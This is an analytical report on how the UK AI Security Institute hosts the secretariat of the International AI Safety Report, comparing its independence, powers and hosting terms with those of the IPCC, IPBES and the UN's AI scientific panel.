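# Government-hosted secretariats for international AI assessments

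## What a secretariat does and why its host matters

A scientific assessment is a synthesis of existing research that experts write for governments. The experts judge how far to trust published findings, and set out what the evidence supports and where researchers still disagree. *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* (Hughes, 2024) draws on a definition from the Global Environmental Assessment project, a group of scholars who began studying assessments in 1995. They define an assessment as the whole social process that turns expert knowledge into documents for decision-makers, including the meetings and drafting as well as the finished report.

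Assessments also do not give policy advice. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) describe the ideal as policy-relevant and policy-neutral. An assessment should inform decisions that governments face without telling them what to decide, because advice would weaken its scientific credibility and politicize it.

An assessment's secretariat is the staff who run it. They recruit, convene, schedule, collate comments and publish, but they do not formally decide the findings. The host is the government or organisation that employs those staff and gives them a legal and physical home. The host is usually a UN body, but for the International AI Safety Report it is mostly the government of one country.

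### Four assessments

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report (the Report) around the time of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts, but Bengio has the final say. The secretariat is in the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

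The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its 195 member governments meet in a plenary and approve the summary of each report line by line. A full round of reports takes five to seven years. The secretariat works from WMO's headquarters in Geneva.

IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity and ecosystem services, follows the same pattern, with somewhat lighter scrutiny of the summaries. Governments founded it in Panama City in April 2012 and chose Bonn as the secretariat's seat (IISD, 2012). UNEP provides the secretariat.

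The newest of the four is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, its 40 members took up their posts in February 2026 and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They released a preliminary report in July 2026 and a first thematic brief in September, which the panel announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). No UN body has to approve what they write.

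### The host among the other parties

The host of an assessment's secretariat has a different role from the commissioner, who asks for the work, the funder, who pays for it, the chair, who leads it, and the authors, who write it. One government can have several of these roles. The UK commissioned the Report and hosts its secretariat, but it does not supply the chair or, officially, any of the judgements in the text. The UK is not quite the only host, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) credit nine secretariat staff at AISI and five at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

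At the UN-hosted bodies, the host and the main funders are different parties. Biermann's *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations in the Anthropocene* cites figures showing that seventeen countries provide 95 percent of the IPCC's income and four countries (Germany, Norway, the UK and the US) provide 77 percent of the IPBES secretariat's income. None of those governments employs the central staff. A funder's main threat is to stop paying, which is drastic and public, whereas a host deals with the staff every working day.

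The UN hosts the IPCC's secretariat in Geneva, but the IPCC also has small, nationally hosted staffs that are more like the British arrangement. Each of its three working groups has a technical support unit that helps the group's leaders produce their volume. The government of the group's developed-country co-chair pays for the unit, which is normally based in or near the co-chair's institution.

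### The work, in order

A secretariat's first task is to help recruit writers. Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the secretariat handles the administration and advises the chair on whom to appoint, and the chair decides. The secretariat can still influence the choice through the shortlist, because a busy chair will probably accept a sensible list without much change.

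The secretariat then convenes the advisers. Governments pick their own nominees to the Expert Advisory Panel, so the staff have little say over who sits on it. They have more say over what a meeting covers and which papers members receive. According to the IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026), for a two-day session of the IPCC's scientific leadership in February 2026, with 62 participants, the staff finalised the agenda, sent the invitations, gave 18 people travel support and helped prepare 20 documents. They did this with the chair and vice-chairs, which limits how far anyone could skew an agenda alone.

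A secretariat's freedom over scheduling depends on whether there is a plenary. Under IPBES rules, member governments, or failing that their elected bureau, decide the venue and dates of each session, and the secretariat sends out the notices. The Report has no plenary, and its secretariat is responsible for delivering the text on time. The resulting internal deadlines determine how long authors can keep adding new evidence, which is a real constraint in AI research.

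Once there is a draft, someone has to send it to reviewers. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early versions. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior advisers, and to representatives of industry and civil society. The acknowledgements list 18 firms, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and about 30 civil-society organisations. Whoever chooses the reviewers influences which objections the authors hear. The length of the review period also matters, because a ministry with two AI specialists needs longer than one with fifty.

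Staff probably have the most discretion when they collate reviewers' comments, and this is certainly the work that outsiders can see least. Reviewers from thirty-odd governments and organisations send in remarks that overlap and contradict one another. The secretariat gathers the advisory panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Its staff have to merge duplicates, decide which remarks concern only wording, and choose whether to raise the awkward ones with the chair or leave them far down a spreadsheet. The chair and the writers still make the decisions, but they work from the comments that reach them, as merged and sorted by the staff.

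Publishing involves copy-editing, translation, setting a release date and running a website. The UK government published the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), on its own site with executive summaries in five other languages, and later moved it to a separate site. This work seems more mechanical than the secretariat's other tasks, but it leaves some room for judgement. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on making the text suit a policy audience, and advice about what officials will find clear or useful can become advice about what to put first.

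The bodies describe their secretariats' work modestly. The founding decisions quoted in IPBES's *Administering the secretariat for the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform* (2012) provide for a central secretariat "dealing with administrative functions only". The United Nations calls the role of the UN AI Panel's secretariat "enabling", but its description also includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", and it is hard to say in advance how far that support could extend.

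### Why staff without a vote can matter

Political scientists often analyse secretariats using principal–agent theory. A principal hands a task to an agent who knows more about the work and may want something slightly different. The principal cannot write instructions for every case or watch everything, so the agent has some freedom. The power to appoint, pay, promote and dismiss limits that freedom, so staff tend to answer to whoever holds it.

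*Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on international environmental bureaucracies (Jörgens, Kolleck and Well, 2024), reviews work suggesting that a secretariat has more freedom to act when many states share control of it, because staff can side with some members against others, and less when power is concentrated in one state or a few. An official in Geneva serves 195 governments that disagree with each other, while an official in AISI reports through a line of managers to a UK minister. If the theory is right, the AISI official will find it harder to act against the host's wishes. The theory does not cover whether the host has any wishes about the findings.

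There is decent evidence that secretariats shape outcomes they have no formal power over. In the best-known study, published in 2009, Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner found that secretariats do this by influencing what governments know, the norms they negotiate, and how they carry out their agreements. Jörgens and colleagues point to the biodiversity convention, whose secretariat traditionally drafted the decisions that governments then adopted. Negotiators rewrote the drafts on contested subjects but often accepted those on technical subjects with only minor changes. A similar pattern would be a concern in an assessment, where most of the text is technical and few readers have the time to contest it.

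This literature is a limited guide, though. Jörgens and colleagues concede that concrete examples of staff influence are scarce, because staff tend to work out of sight and present their own preferences as somebody else's. The examples mostly concern treaties, where the product is a negotiated decision rather than a review of the science. Biermann and Siebenhüner's standard definition of an international bureaucracy also requires it to be beyond the direct control of any single national government, which the AISI part of the Report's secretariat is not. Scholars in this field mostly ask whether staff have escaped the control of the states that are supposed to oversee them, whereas the concern with AISI is that one government may have too much control over the staff.

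Hughes's study of the IPCC is more directly relevant, and its main finding is that working closely on the text matters more than formal rank. The Geneva secretariat is the organisation's permanent centre, but Hughes describes it as an enabler with minimal involvement in the daily construction of the reports. The technical support units administer author selection, manage the review, edit and harmonise the chapters, and know better than anyone how the draft is progressing. After a staffing review began in 2008, the IPCC's secretary asked for two science officers. The governments' task group refused because it wanted the secretariat to look after the quality of the process and leave the substance to the units.

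The Report does not divide this work between a secretariat and technical support units, as the IPCC does. The 2026 edition credits no technical support unit, and its secretariat does some of what those units do (helping with recruitment, running the review, coordinating edits) as well as the meetings and logistics that the IPCC leaves to its Geneva secretariat. But the lead writers work outside the UK government, and they and the chapter leads do much of the scientific drafting and revision. AISI's staff therefore seem to be more involved in the text than the IPCC's Geneva secretariat, but less than a technical support unit headed by a working scientist.

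Hughes also argues that a government hosting a technical support unit gains inside knowledge of the assessment, which it can use in the plenary. At the October 2010 plenary, the United States and Switzerland, which each hosted a unit, spoke most often, making 50 and 43 of the 433 interventions from the floor. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Saudi Arabia came third with 33 and hosted no unit, while Germany, the third host, made 24. Countries that care a great deal about climate science may also be more likely both to volunteer as hosts and to speak often.

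### Independence in fact and in appearance

An assessment's independence from its host can be actual or perceived. Actual independence is the degree to which the findings would be the same if the host had different interests. Nobody can observe this directly, because the same assessment can't be run under two hosts, so it has to be inferred from who held which powers and how they used them. Perceived independence is the degree to which governments, scientists and the public believe that the host did not shape the findings, which can be measured by asking them.

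A secretariat's neutrality and its reputation for neutrality can exist without each other. Biermann notes that funding for the IPCC and IPBES does not depend on what their assessments conclude, but asks what would happen if an assessment went strongly against the interests of the countries paying for the secretariat. Biermann cites no interference, so the doubt comes from the funding arrangement alone. Conversely, a treaty secretariat could cultivate a reputation for neutrality while quietly steering a technical decision through its own draft. Delegates would then trust it on that decision when they should not.

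The UK government, which hosted the secretariat, said of the 2025 edition that "There was no industry or government influence over the content." That may well be true, but a government that already distrusts the UK has little reason to believe it.

### Three levers

Host control is the host's power over an assessment's staff, timing, scope or publication, whether or not the host uses it. Even unused, this power can have effects. Staff who know that the host ministry decides their next posting may avoid displeasing it without being asked, and a foreign official may discount a finding merely because the ministry could have influenced it.

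Staffing is the most general of the three levers, because staff carry out every task above and the host decides who they are. The second lever is timing and scope. A host that influences the schedule or the list of questions can affect what the assessment is about, or whether it arrives before the summit where governments meant to use it, without changing any of the text. Review and publication come last in the process and involve the text most directly. This lever covers who sees the draft, whose comments the authors receive in full, and who could delay or withhold the finished text.

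## How the UK government came to run the Report's secretariat

The UK has these powers because it hosted a summit. On 2 November 2023, the second day of the meeting at Bletchley Park, it issued a statement as the summit's chair, titled *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). According to the statement, 29 countries and the European Union had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The UK also announced two decisions of its own. It had commissioned Bengio to chair the report, and it would set up the secretariat. The only reason it gave for either decision was that it was hosting the summit.

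Much about the report was settled before Bengio had any written powers. It would cover the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations and come out before the next summit. According to the UK government's summary of the summit, DSIT commissioned Bengio, and Michelle Donelan, the minister who ran DSIT, said in a UK government press release in May 2024 that she had commissioned him herself. AISI, whose staff would run the report, was also part of DSIT.

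People involved have described the Report's origin differently. Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, describes an international mandate that followed a resolution by 30 countries. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) lists the interim edition as the third of the institute's own "products", after its safety tests and a piece of open-source software. Kyle (2025), writing to a parliamentary committee as technology secretary, combined the two accounts, saying that the report delivered on the mandate of the nations at Bletchley and that the UK commissioned it as host.

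Kyle's version fits the record best. The other governments backed the project, but the text the UK published was a chair's statement rather than a resolution, and it presents the choice of chair and secretariat as the UK's alone. A sceptical government could reasonably conclude that it had agreed to support a report without agreeing to who would run it.

### What AISI is in law

The UK government set out AISI's purpose in a policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers had announced in April 2023, and the paper turned the taskforce into a permanent institute with immediate effect. Ministers created AISI by announcement, without an Act of Parliament, and they can reorganise it the same way.

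AISI is a directorate, or management division, of a ministry, though the word "institute" may lead foreign readers to think of a university centre or a national academy. A directorate has no legal personality, so the ministry employs AISI's staff and signs its contracts. AISI's regular employees are therefore civil servants. Secondees are a partial exception, and the 2023 paper thanked companies and civil-society organisations for offering to lend people. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), accurately called AISI a part of the British state.

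At one point the government seemed likely to change this. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described media reports that DSIT wanted an AI bill to turn AISI into an arm's-length body. Ministers fund such bodies and set their general purpose, but the bodies usually have their own boards and run themselves day to day. The bill would also have made AI companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding. By October 2026, the government had still not introduced its promised legislation on the most powerful AI developers (Rough, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing, 2026), and AISI remained inside the government.

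The ministry above AISI did change in 2026. On 22 July the prime minister broke up DSIT and, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, gave responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and the cabinet. The UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page now describes DSIT as a department that existed until 2026. In October the AI Security Institute's home page still described it as a directorate of DSIT, and at the end of November the same label was at the foot of the page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The website is probably out of date, since the Cabinet Office announced AISI's new vice-chair in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

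AISI has moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office and kept the same legal form. The move changed which ministry employs the British part of the Report's secretariat, but the governments on the Expert Advisory Panel had no formal say in it. The Cabinet Office also leads on AI strategy and on the use of AI across the civil service, and a new taskforce at the centre of government is responsible for using AI to support growth. DSIT similarly combined promoting AI with studying its risks, so the main difference is that the secretariat is now closer to the prime minister. The last full edition of the Report came out five months before the reorganisation, too early to show any effect.

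### What else the host does

Running the secretariat is a small part of the AI Security Institute's work. In June 2026 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, most of it for testing AI models and researching their risks. This work makes it a knowledgeable host, but also gives it interests in the subject that a purely administrative office would not have.

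One of those interests is access to models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies cooperating voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) shows how fragile that cooperation can be. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. AISI therefore has some reason not to annoy the US government or the companies whose products the Report assesses.

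Some evidence suggests that the dependence has not made AISI timid. AISI announced in its May 2024 progress report that even basic "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) worked on the models it had tested. But those models were already public, so AISI did not need anyone's permission to test them, and the finding is weaker evidence of how it would handle bad results for a model that a company had shown it privately.

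Besides the secretariat, AISI has two direct ties to the Report. Bengio, who chairs the Report, sits on the advisory board of AISI, whose staff also advise him. In May 2024, the board's members included the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. The 2023 policy paper also anticipated that AISI's own research would inform the Report. This is hard to avoid because few organisations outside the AI companies test the most advanced models, and a review that ignored AISI's results would be worse. But it means that AISI produces some of the evidence assessed in the Report, which is a good reason to have people outside AISI assess that evidence.

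### The division of powers on paper

On 1 February 2024 the UK government published the Report's "principles and procedures" in 33 numbered paragraphs. Under these, the chair makes the decisions and the secretariat does most of the supporting work.

| Matter | Who decides | What the secretariat does |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The chair | Advises, under a general duty to advise the chair "in all their duties" |
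| Writers | The chair | Runs the recruitment and advises on the mix of people |
| Members of the Expert Advisory Panel | Each government or organisation, by nomination | Leads the formation of the panel and convenes it |
| Content and wording | The chair, with advice from the panel | Collates the panel's comments, coordinates edits, and advises on suiting the text to a policy audience |
| Disputes within the panel | The chair, if the members cannot reach consensus | Works with the chair to bring members to agreement |
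| Reports after 2024 | Not specified | Explores the options |

This is a strong position for a chair. Bengio could reject every piece of advice from the secretariat and still be within the rules. No government can veto a sentence, and that includes the UK. (Panel members who still disagree at the end can have their views noted, and the first two editions were Crown copyright.)

Under these rules, the secretariat could still influence a busy chair by offering a ready shortlist, and Bengio had a few months at most to assemble a team and produce a draft for the second quarter of 2024. He hardly needed civil servants to suggest machine-learning researchers, but a computer scientist would know fewer candidates in other fields the Report covers, such as biological weapons and the labour market, and would have more reason to accept the secretariat's suggestions.

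Advice on the policy audience is harder to assess because it depends on which policymakers the staff have in mind. AISI's staff work among British officials and have no comparable daily contact with officials in Nairobi or Jakarta. They could unintentionally steer the text towards the questions British officials are asking. The panel is supposed to correct for this, but the procedures require it to meet only twice for each report, while the secretariat should meet the chair "regularly".

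Of the tasks in the table, seeking consensus on content among the panel's members (second-last row) looks least like administration. The chair and the secretariat are jointly responsible for it. Anyone who brokers an agreement ends up proposing compromise wording, or at least deciding whose objection to take up first. The UK also has its own nominee on the panel, who in 2024 was Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser. If McLean had disagreed with another member about a paragraph, the staff helping to settle it would have been civil servants of her own government. The chair could overrule both McLean and the staff, which limits the danger, but no other country's nominee had colleagues in the secretariat.

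The important choice in forming the panel was which governments could nominate a member. The procedures gave a seat to each country represented at Bletchley and to the UN, and the UK had drawn up the Bletchley guest list. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) joined later, so the membership could change.

The procedures give neither the chair nor the panel power to hire, instruct or remove the secretariat's staff. They do not cover what happens if the chair and the secretariat fall out, or how the chair would be replaced. They call for transparency about the interests of contributors to the Report, but do not make clear whether the secretariat's staff count as contributors. They also promise an open process, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". That exception may have been routine drafting, but it could cover a lot at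 an institute with close links to the intelligence agencies.

### Who set the procedures

Accounts differ on who set the Report's principles and procedures. The UK government's page for the 2025 edition describes them as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Pouget and colleagues reportedly say the UK set them unilaterally. The difference affects how independent the Report appears, because governments have more reason to trust a chair's final say if they accepted it themselves.

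The dates partly support the second view. The UK government's press release of 1 February 2024, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, both introduced the panel and announced the guiding principles. According to the release, the panel's 32 members would "now set to work". The government described the principles as "inspired by" best practice at bodies such as the IPCC and did not mention the panel agreeing to them. The claim that the panel agreed appears almost a year later, in January 2025, without the date of any meeting at which it did so.

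None of this rules out agreement on the procedures. Governments must have nominated their experts before the announcement, so the UK could have sent them a draft in January and asked for objections. The panel could also have endorsed the text at its first meeting. If it did, it seems to have made no changes, because the government's page for the procedures records no revisions in 2024.

The two accounts may both be true. The UK government probably wrote the rules more or less alone, published them, and then got the consent of the people who had to work under them, with Bengio involved at some stage. The documents support British authorship fairly well, but they don't show whether the panel had a real chance to change anything. The minutes of its first meeting, or the emails sent with a draft, would settle that. Until someone publishes them, "agreed" is best read as meaning only that the panel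 accepted the rules.

The UK government has at times overstated the panel's power. On its page for the interim edition, it wrote that the panel had overseen the work. Under the procedures, the chair oversees the work and the panel gives advice.

### The review that was due

The rules on organisation and disputes, including everything in the table except the last row, covered only the first two publications, the interim edition of May 2024 and the full edition of January 2025. The procedures also provided that they and the principles "should be reviewed and updated" before any further reports, the first of which was the February 2026 edition.

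There is no sign of a published review. The procedures are on the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report* (2024). As of October 2025, four months before the new edition, the page's change log listed only the original publication and a July 2025 update to the list of panel members. That update fits a separate provision that the panel's membership should be reconsidered after each summit, as the Paris summit had taken place in February. The page still presented the 2024 document as the basis for the second report, even though the document's central rules had formally expired.

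The government may have carried out a review without publishing it, or a new version may have appeared elsewhere, since the Report had moved to a separate website by then. The 2026 edition kept the main features of the old arrangement, with a panel that advises and a chair who decides, so the lapse may have made little difference to the writers. It matters more to outsiders, because anyone checking in late 2025 whether AISI's staff were staying within their role would have found only rules written for the previous report.

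### The promise of an international home

The 2024 procedures also asked the secretariat to explore how to deliver reports after 2024, and to aim to announce a plan before the second publication. The host's own staff were therefore responsible for working out options for the future of a project they were running. The closest thing to a plan came out on 29 January 2025, the same day as the full edition. In the notes to editors of its press release *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the UK government committed to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025.

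The page for the 2025 edition gives a slightly different account, in which the UK had agreed this with the participating countries. If so, the interim arrangement has a stronger basis in international consent than the original one, which the UK had announced on its own at Bletchley. Neither account names the countries or describes how they agreed. Both arrangements are political promises rather than contracts, and a later government could drop them with few legal consequences. But the promise came from the UK government as a whole, not from DSIT, so it still applied after DSIT ended.

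The wording sets no deadline, gives no criteria for a "suitable" home and does not specify who has to agree. "International" seems to rule out handing the job to another single government, though it could cover a UN body, a new organisation or a consortium of institutes. According to the press release, discussions in several forums would inform the decision. The forums named are the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024, and the Network of AI Safety Institutes, to which AISI belongs. Clara Chappaz, then France's AI minister, said in the same release that the work must continue in the long term, but did not suggest where.

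Oddly, the UK's term as host had no end date, unlike the chair's. Bengio needed a further extension to lead the 2026 edition, while the UK could stay until the other countries agreed on a replacement. Thirty governments usually disagree, so this arrangement strongly favours the incumbent. The UK may not have intended this. A government that wanted to keep control could have left out the promise, and an open-ended commitment also protects the Report from losing its staff mid-edition. When the 2026 edition came out, a year after the promise, most of the secretariat was still at AISI.

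## The terms on which UN bodies host scientific secretariats

The UN is the obvious candidate for the long-term "international home" that the UK government promised the Report, because staff there would not report to one country's ministers. But a UN agency applies its own rules to the staff and may have firm views on who can instruct them. The hosting terms of the IPCC, IPBES and the UN AI Panel differ considerably, especially on whether the host or the assessment body can instruct the secretariat.

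### The IPCC: a secretariat that answers to its hosts

The legal basis of the IPCC's secretariat is a memorandum of understanding between WMO and UNEP, in force since 8 May 1989. The governments that make up the IPCC are not parties to the memorandum.

WMO and UNEP explained their interpretation of the memorandum in written comments in June 2012, which the IPCC (2012) circulated to its members. By their account, the heads of the two agencies created the IPCC with a mandate from the agencies' governing bodies, so the IPCC is a joint panel of WMO and UNEP, and its secretariat is an "integral part" of both. Only the two agencies, acting together, can change the secretariat's terms of reference, which are in an annex. The IPCC's member governments can only recommend changes. The Secretary answers to the heads of WMO and UNEP, and the other staff answer to the Secretary.

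The memorandum gave the secretariat a larger role than it has now, coordinating the production of the scientific reports, including reports on policy options. WMO and UNEP noted in 2012 that the technical support units, which did not exist in 1989, had taken on similar functions and had no institutional link to either agency. The two agencies therefore have firm legal control over the Geneva staff, who do little of the drafting, but none over the nationally hosted staff who work most closely on the text.

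Member governments control the IPCC's work through the plenary. Under the IPCC (2013) governing principles, the plenary takes the major decisions and approves each working group's mandate and work plan. A working group's conclusion is not an official IPCC view until the plenary has accepted it. The host's rules still apply in some cases. For example, if the plenary cannot reach consensus on a procedural question, WMO's general regulations determine how to settle it.

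The IPCC's financial procedures (2011) divide control over money in a similar way. The Secretary drafts a budget and sends it to governments at least 60 days before the session. The plenary adopts it by consensus before the financial year begins, and the Secretary can then reallocate up to 20 percent of any major budget line without further approval. WMO pays for the Secretary and the office, and UNEP pays for the Deputy Secretary. A trust fund, funded mostly by governments, finances the IPCC's activities. WMO's financial regulations apply to anything the procedures don't cover, and WMO's executive council chooses the external auditor, though the plenary must accept the choice.

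These procedures do not let WMO or UNEP remove a budget line because they dislike the assessment it funds. Their most drastic power is to close the trust fund jointly, after giving governments six months' notice. They are unlikely to do so, because largely the same governments belong to WMO, UNEP and the IPCC.

### The attempt to make the secretariat answer to governments

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures after critics found errors in its 2007 report. The UN and the IPCC requested the review, but neither the IPCC nor its two hosts had any control over it. The reviewers recommended an executive committee to act between plenaries. They also wanted the IPCC to elect an executive director, a senior scientist who would run the secretariat for the length of one assessment.

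The IPCC's governments created the executive committee but not the post of elected director, whose holder would have owed the job to them rather than to WMO and UNEP. They kept a Secretary whom the two agencies appoint, and gave the Secretary an advisory seat on the committee.

In May 2012 the IPCC (2012) sent governments a task group's draft of new terms of reference for the secretariat. The draft would have made the secretariat "accountable to the Panel", meaning the member governments, for carrying out its mandate. It would have been accountable through the chair and the executive committee, but that phrase was in square brackets, which usually mark text that negotiators have not settled. The secretariat would have remained accountable to WMO and UNEP only for the resources that those two bodies managed on the IPCC's behalf. It would also have been given the new task of guiding the technical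 support units.

WMO and UNEP objected strongly in comments dated 7 June 2012, the second day of the plenary that was due to consider the draft. They called the accountability clause a fundamental change. In their view, it treated the IPCC as an independent body, like one created by treaty, with WMO and UNEP merely supplying services on request. They also argued that the plenary had no authority to adopt the new terms.

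The text that the IPCC (2012) adopted at the same session has no accountability clause. It lists the secretariat's functions, with an opening sentence that ties them to the 1989 memorandum, and no longer includes the task of guiding the technical support units. The secretariat "supports" the plenary, the chair and the other elected leaders, and carries out any other task that the plenary, the bureau or the executive committee assigns. The governments also asked the chair to keep contributing to the recruitment and appraisal of the two most senior staff, but through WMO's and UNEP's own procedures.

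The hosts seem to have got their way, since the adopted text meets the agencies' main objection almost exactly. However, the documents don't record what delegates said, and some governments may have disliked the clause for other reasons. Governments can give the secretariat work, but the Secretary, who is in charge of doing it, answers to two other organisations. If the plenary and WMO gave the Secretary conflicting instructions, the plenary would have no clear right to prevail.

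The 2012 dispute may matter less than it appears. The agencies objected on the grounds of their legal position and the consistency of their rules, and none of the objections concerned climate science. The dispute is stronger evidence that UN hosts defend their authority over staff than that they use it to influence findings.

### IPBES: a secretariat with two lines of authority

Seven months later, UNEP accepted roughly the same clause for IPBES that it had resisted for the IPCC. In January 2013, the first IPBES plenary asked UNEP to provide a secretariat that would be "solely accountable" to the plenary on policy and programmatic matters.

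The difference is probably due to the two bodies' legal status. WMO and UNEP created the IPCC, whereas governments created IPBES and took care to keep it outside the UN. Governments had earlier agreed in Busan, South Korea, to set up the platform, and the General Assembly took note of that agreement. According to the history published by IPBES, the UN's lawyers advised that this had not made the platform a UN body. At the founding meeting in Panama City, governments then declared IPBES "an independent intergovernmental body" and left the first plenary to decide its link with the UN.

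According to a background document for the first IPBES plenary, governments invited four UN organisations to submit a joint proposal for hosting a single administrative secretariat. These were UNEP, UNESCO (the education, science and culture agency), the Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Development Programme. The proposal was to clarify what each would be responsible for, and to give the advantages, disadvantages and likely costs of each option. The IPBES governments were involved before there was a host and could compare offers, whereas the IPCC's member governments worked within the terms of hosts that were already in place.

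The 2013 decision makes UNEP responsible for the secretariat's administration, which would ordinarily include contracts, pay, purchasing and accounts. The plenary is responsible for substance, including which assessments to carry out and what the staff should work on. The word "solely" in the decision means that UNEP does not share this responsibility. If the plenary commissioned an assessment whose likely conclusions embarrassed UNEP, UNEP would have no right to tell the staff to delay it, and the head of the secretariat could cite the decision in refusing such an instruction.

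Programme and administrative matters are harder to separate when the plenary's wishes depend on UNEP's administration. Suppose the plenary asks for a new assessment and the secretariat needs two more people to run it. The decision to start is a programme matter, but hiring is an administrative one, and UNEP's procedures apply. If UNEP froze recruitment across the organisation to save money, the assessment would start late even though nobody had given an improper instruction. The accountability clause protects against a host that gives orders, but much less against one that is slow or short-staffed, or that delays deliberately when it suits.

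The founders of IPBES seem to have been content with the IPCC's financial model. The draft financial procedures prepared for the first IPBES plenary repeat parts of the IPCC's nearly word for word. Under the draft, the plenary would adopt the budget, the budget period would match the host's, and the host's financial rules would apply wherever the platform's own left a gap. The draft left the host's name blank because the governments had not yet chosen a host. The main innovation in the IPBES terms was therefore the accountability clause, while the host's power over routine financial administration stayed much as it was at the IPCC.

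UN organisations other than UNEP are also involved. At its second session, the plenary approved the IPBES's *Collaborative partnership arrangement to establish an institutional link*, which connects it with the four organisations that had made the hosting proposal. The arrangement refers to IPBES and the four agencies jointly as the "Partners". The plenary is therefore a party to the arrangement, whereas the IPCC's governments are not parties to the 1989 memorandum. According to a later IPBES document on the partnership, the agencies lend staff to the secretariat, give technical support to the work programme, and help with fundraising and communications.

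Sharing the work among four agencies makes it harder for any one of them to dominate, and theories of bureaucratic autonomy would predict a more independent staff. But seconded officials have two employers. The accountability clause specifies whom the secretariat answers to on programme matters, yet a seconded fisheries expert may still hesitate to criticise the agency that will decide on their next post.

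### The UN AI Panel: support without a budget

The UN AI Panel has the least detailed hosting terms of the three. They are set out in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, which member states adopted by consensus. The Assembly established the panel "within the United Nations", so it could not have the separation that IPBES's founders insisted on.

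In a single paragraph on the secretariat, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to "facilitate, within existing resources and mandates, appropriate Secretariat support" by drawing on capacities across the UN system. The only body named is the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, in which UN organisations coordinate their AI work. The paragraph does not specify a lead office, a number of posts or a budget, and it has no equivalent of the IPBES accountability clause. The Secretary-General could presumably move the job to a different office without asking the Assembly again.

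"Within existing resources" is UN budget language for no new money, so the Secretary-General has to find the staff in offices that already have other work. According to the United Nations, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat under the office's head, Amandeep Gill, an under-secretary-general and the Secretary-General's envoy on technology. Some of the secretariat's members come from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

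The arrangement gave the panel a working office soon after its members took up their posts, with no need to negotiate a host agreement first. The three organisations together also know more about AI policy than any one of them would alone. But a panel that relies on borrowed staff may lose them whenever the lending offices have to cut back, and it has no budget line of its own to defend.

In the same paragraph, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to staff both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN political forum where the panel presents its report to governments and others. The equivalent climate bodies have separate secretariats, the IPCC's in Geneva and the UN climate convention's in Bonn. The digital office also exists to promote international cooperation on technology, so its staff have a professional interest in a panel whose work makes that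 cooperation look necessary. Nothing suggests they have acted on this interest, and scientists on the panel may well agree that cooperation is necessary.

The UN states on the panel's public information page that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work. The resolution contains no such commitment, so a future Secretary-General could interpret the staff's role differently without breaking any rule the Assembly has made.

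The resolution protects the panel's authorship more firmly. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. No more than two can share a nationality or affiliation. UN employees cannot be members, which keeps the host's own staff off the panel, though they can still help with its work. The resolution sets disclosure rules for candidates and members but none for the secretariat.

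The Assembly encourages additional voluntary contributions from states, companies, financial institutions, foundations and other donors, provided the contributions are public. One purpose it names is to pay for people from developing countries to travel to meetings. It does not limit the size of contributions or bar AI developers from making them, so a company could help fund an assessment of its own products as long as the UN disclosed the contribution.

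Publication lets outsiders look for a connection between a donor's interests and the findings, but it does not stop the panel from depending on the donor. An office with no new budget has more reason than most to accept what it is offered. The IPCC has not solved this problem either. Its 2011 financial procedures include a proposed scale of contributions that would cap each government's share at 25 percent of the total, but the governments deferred a decision.

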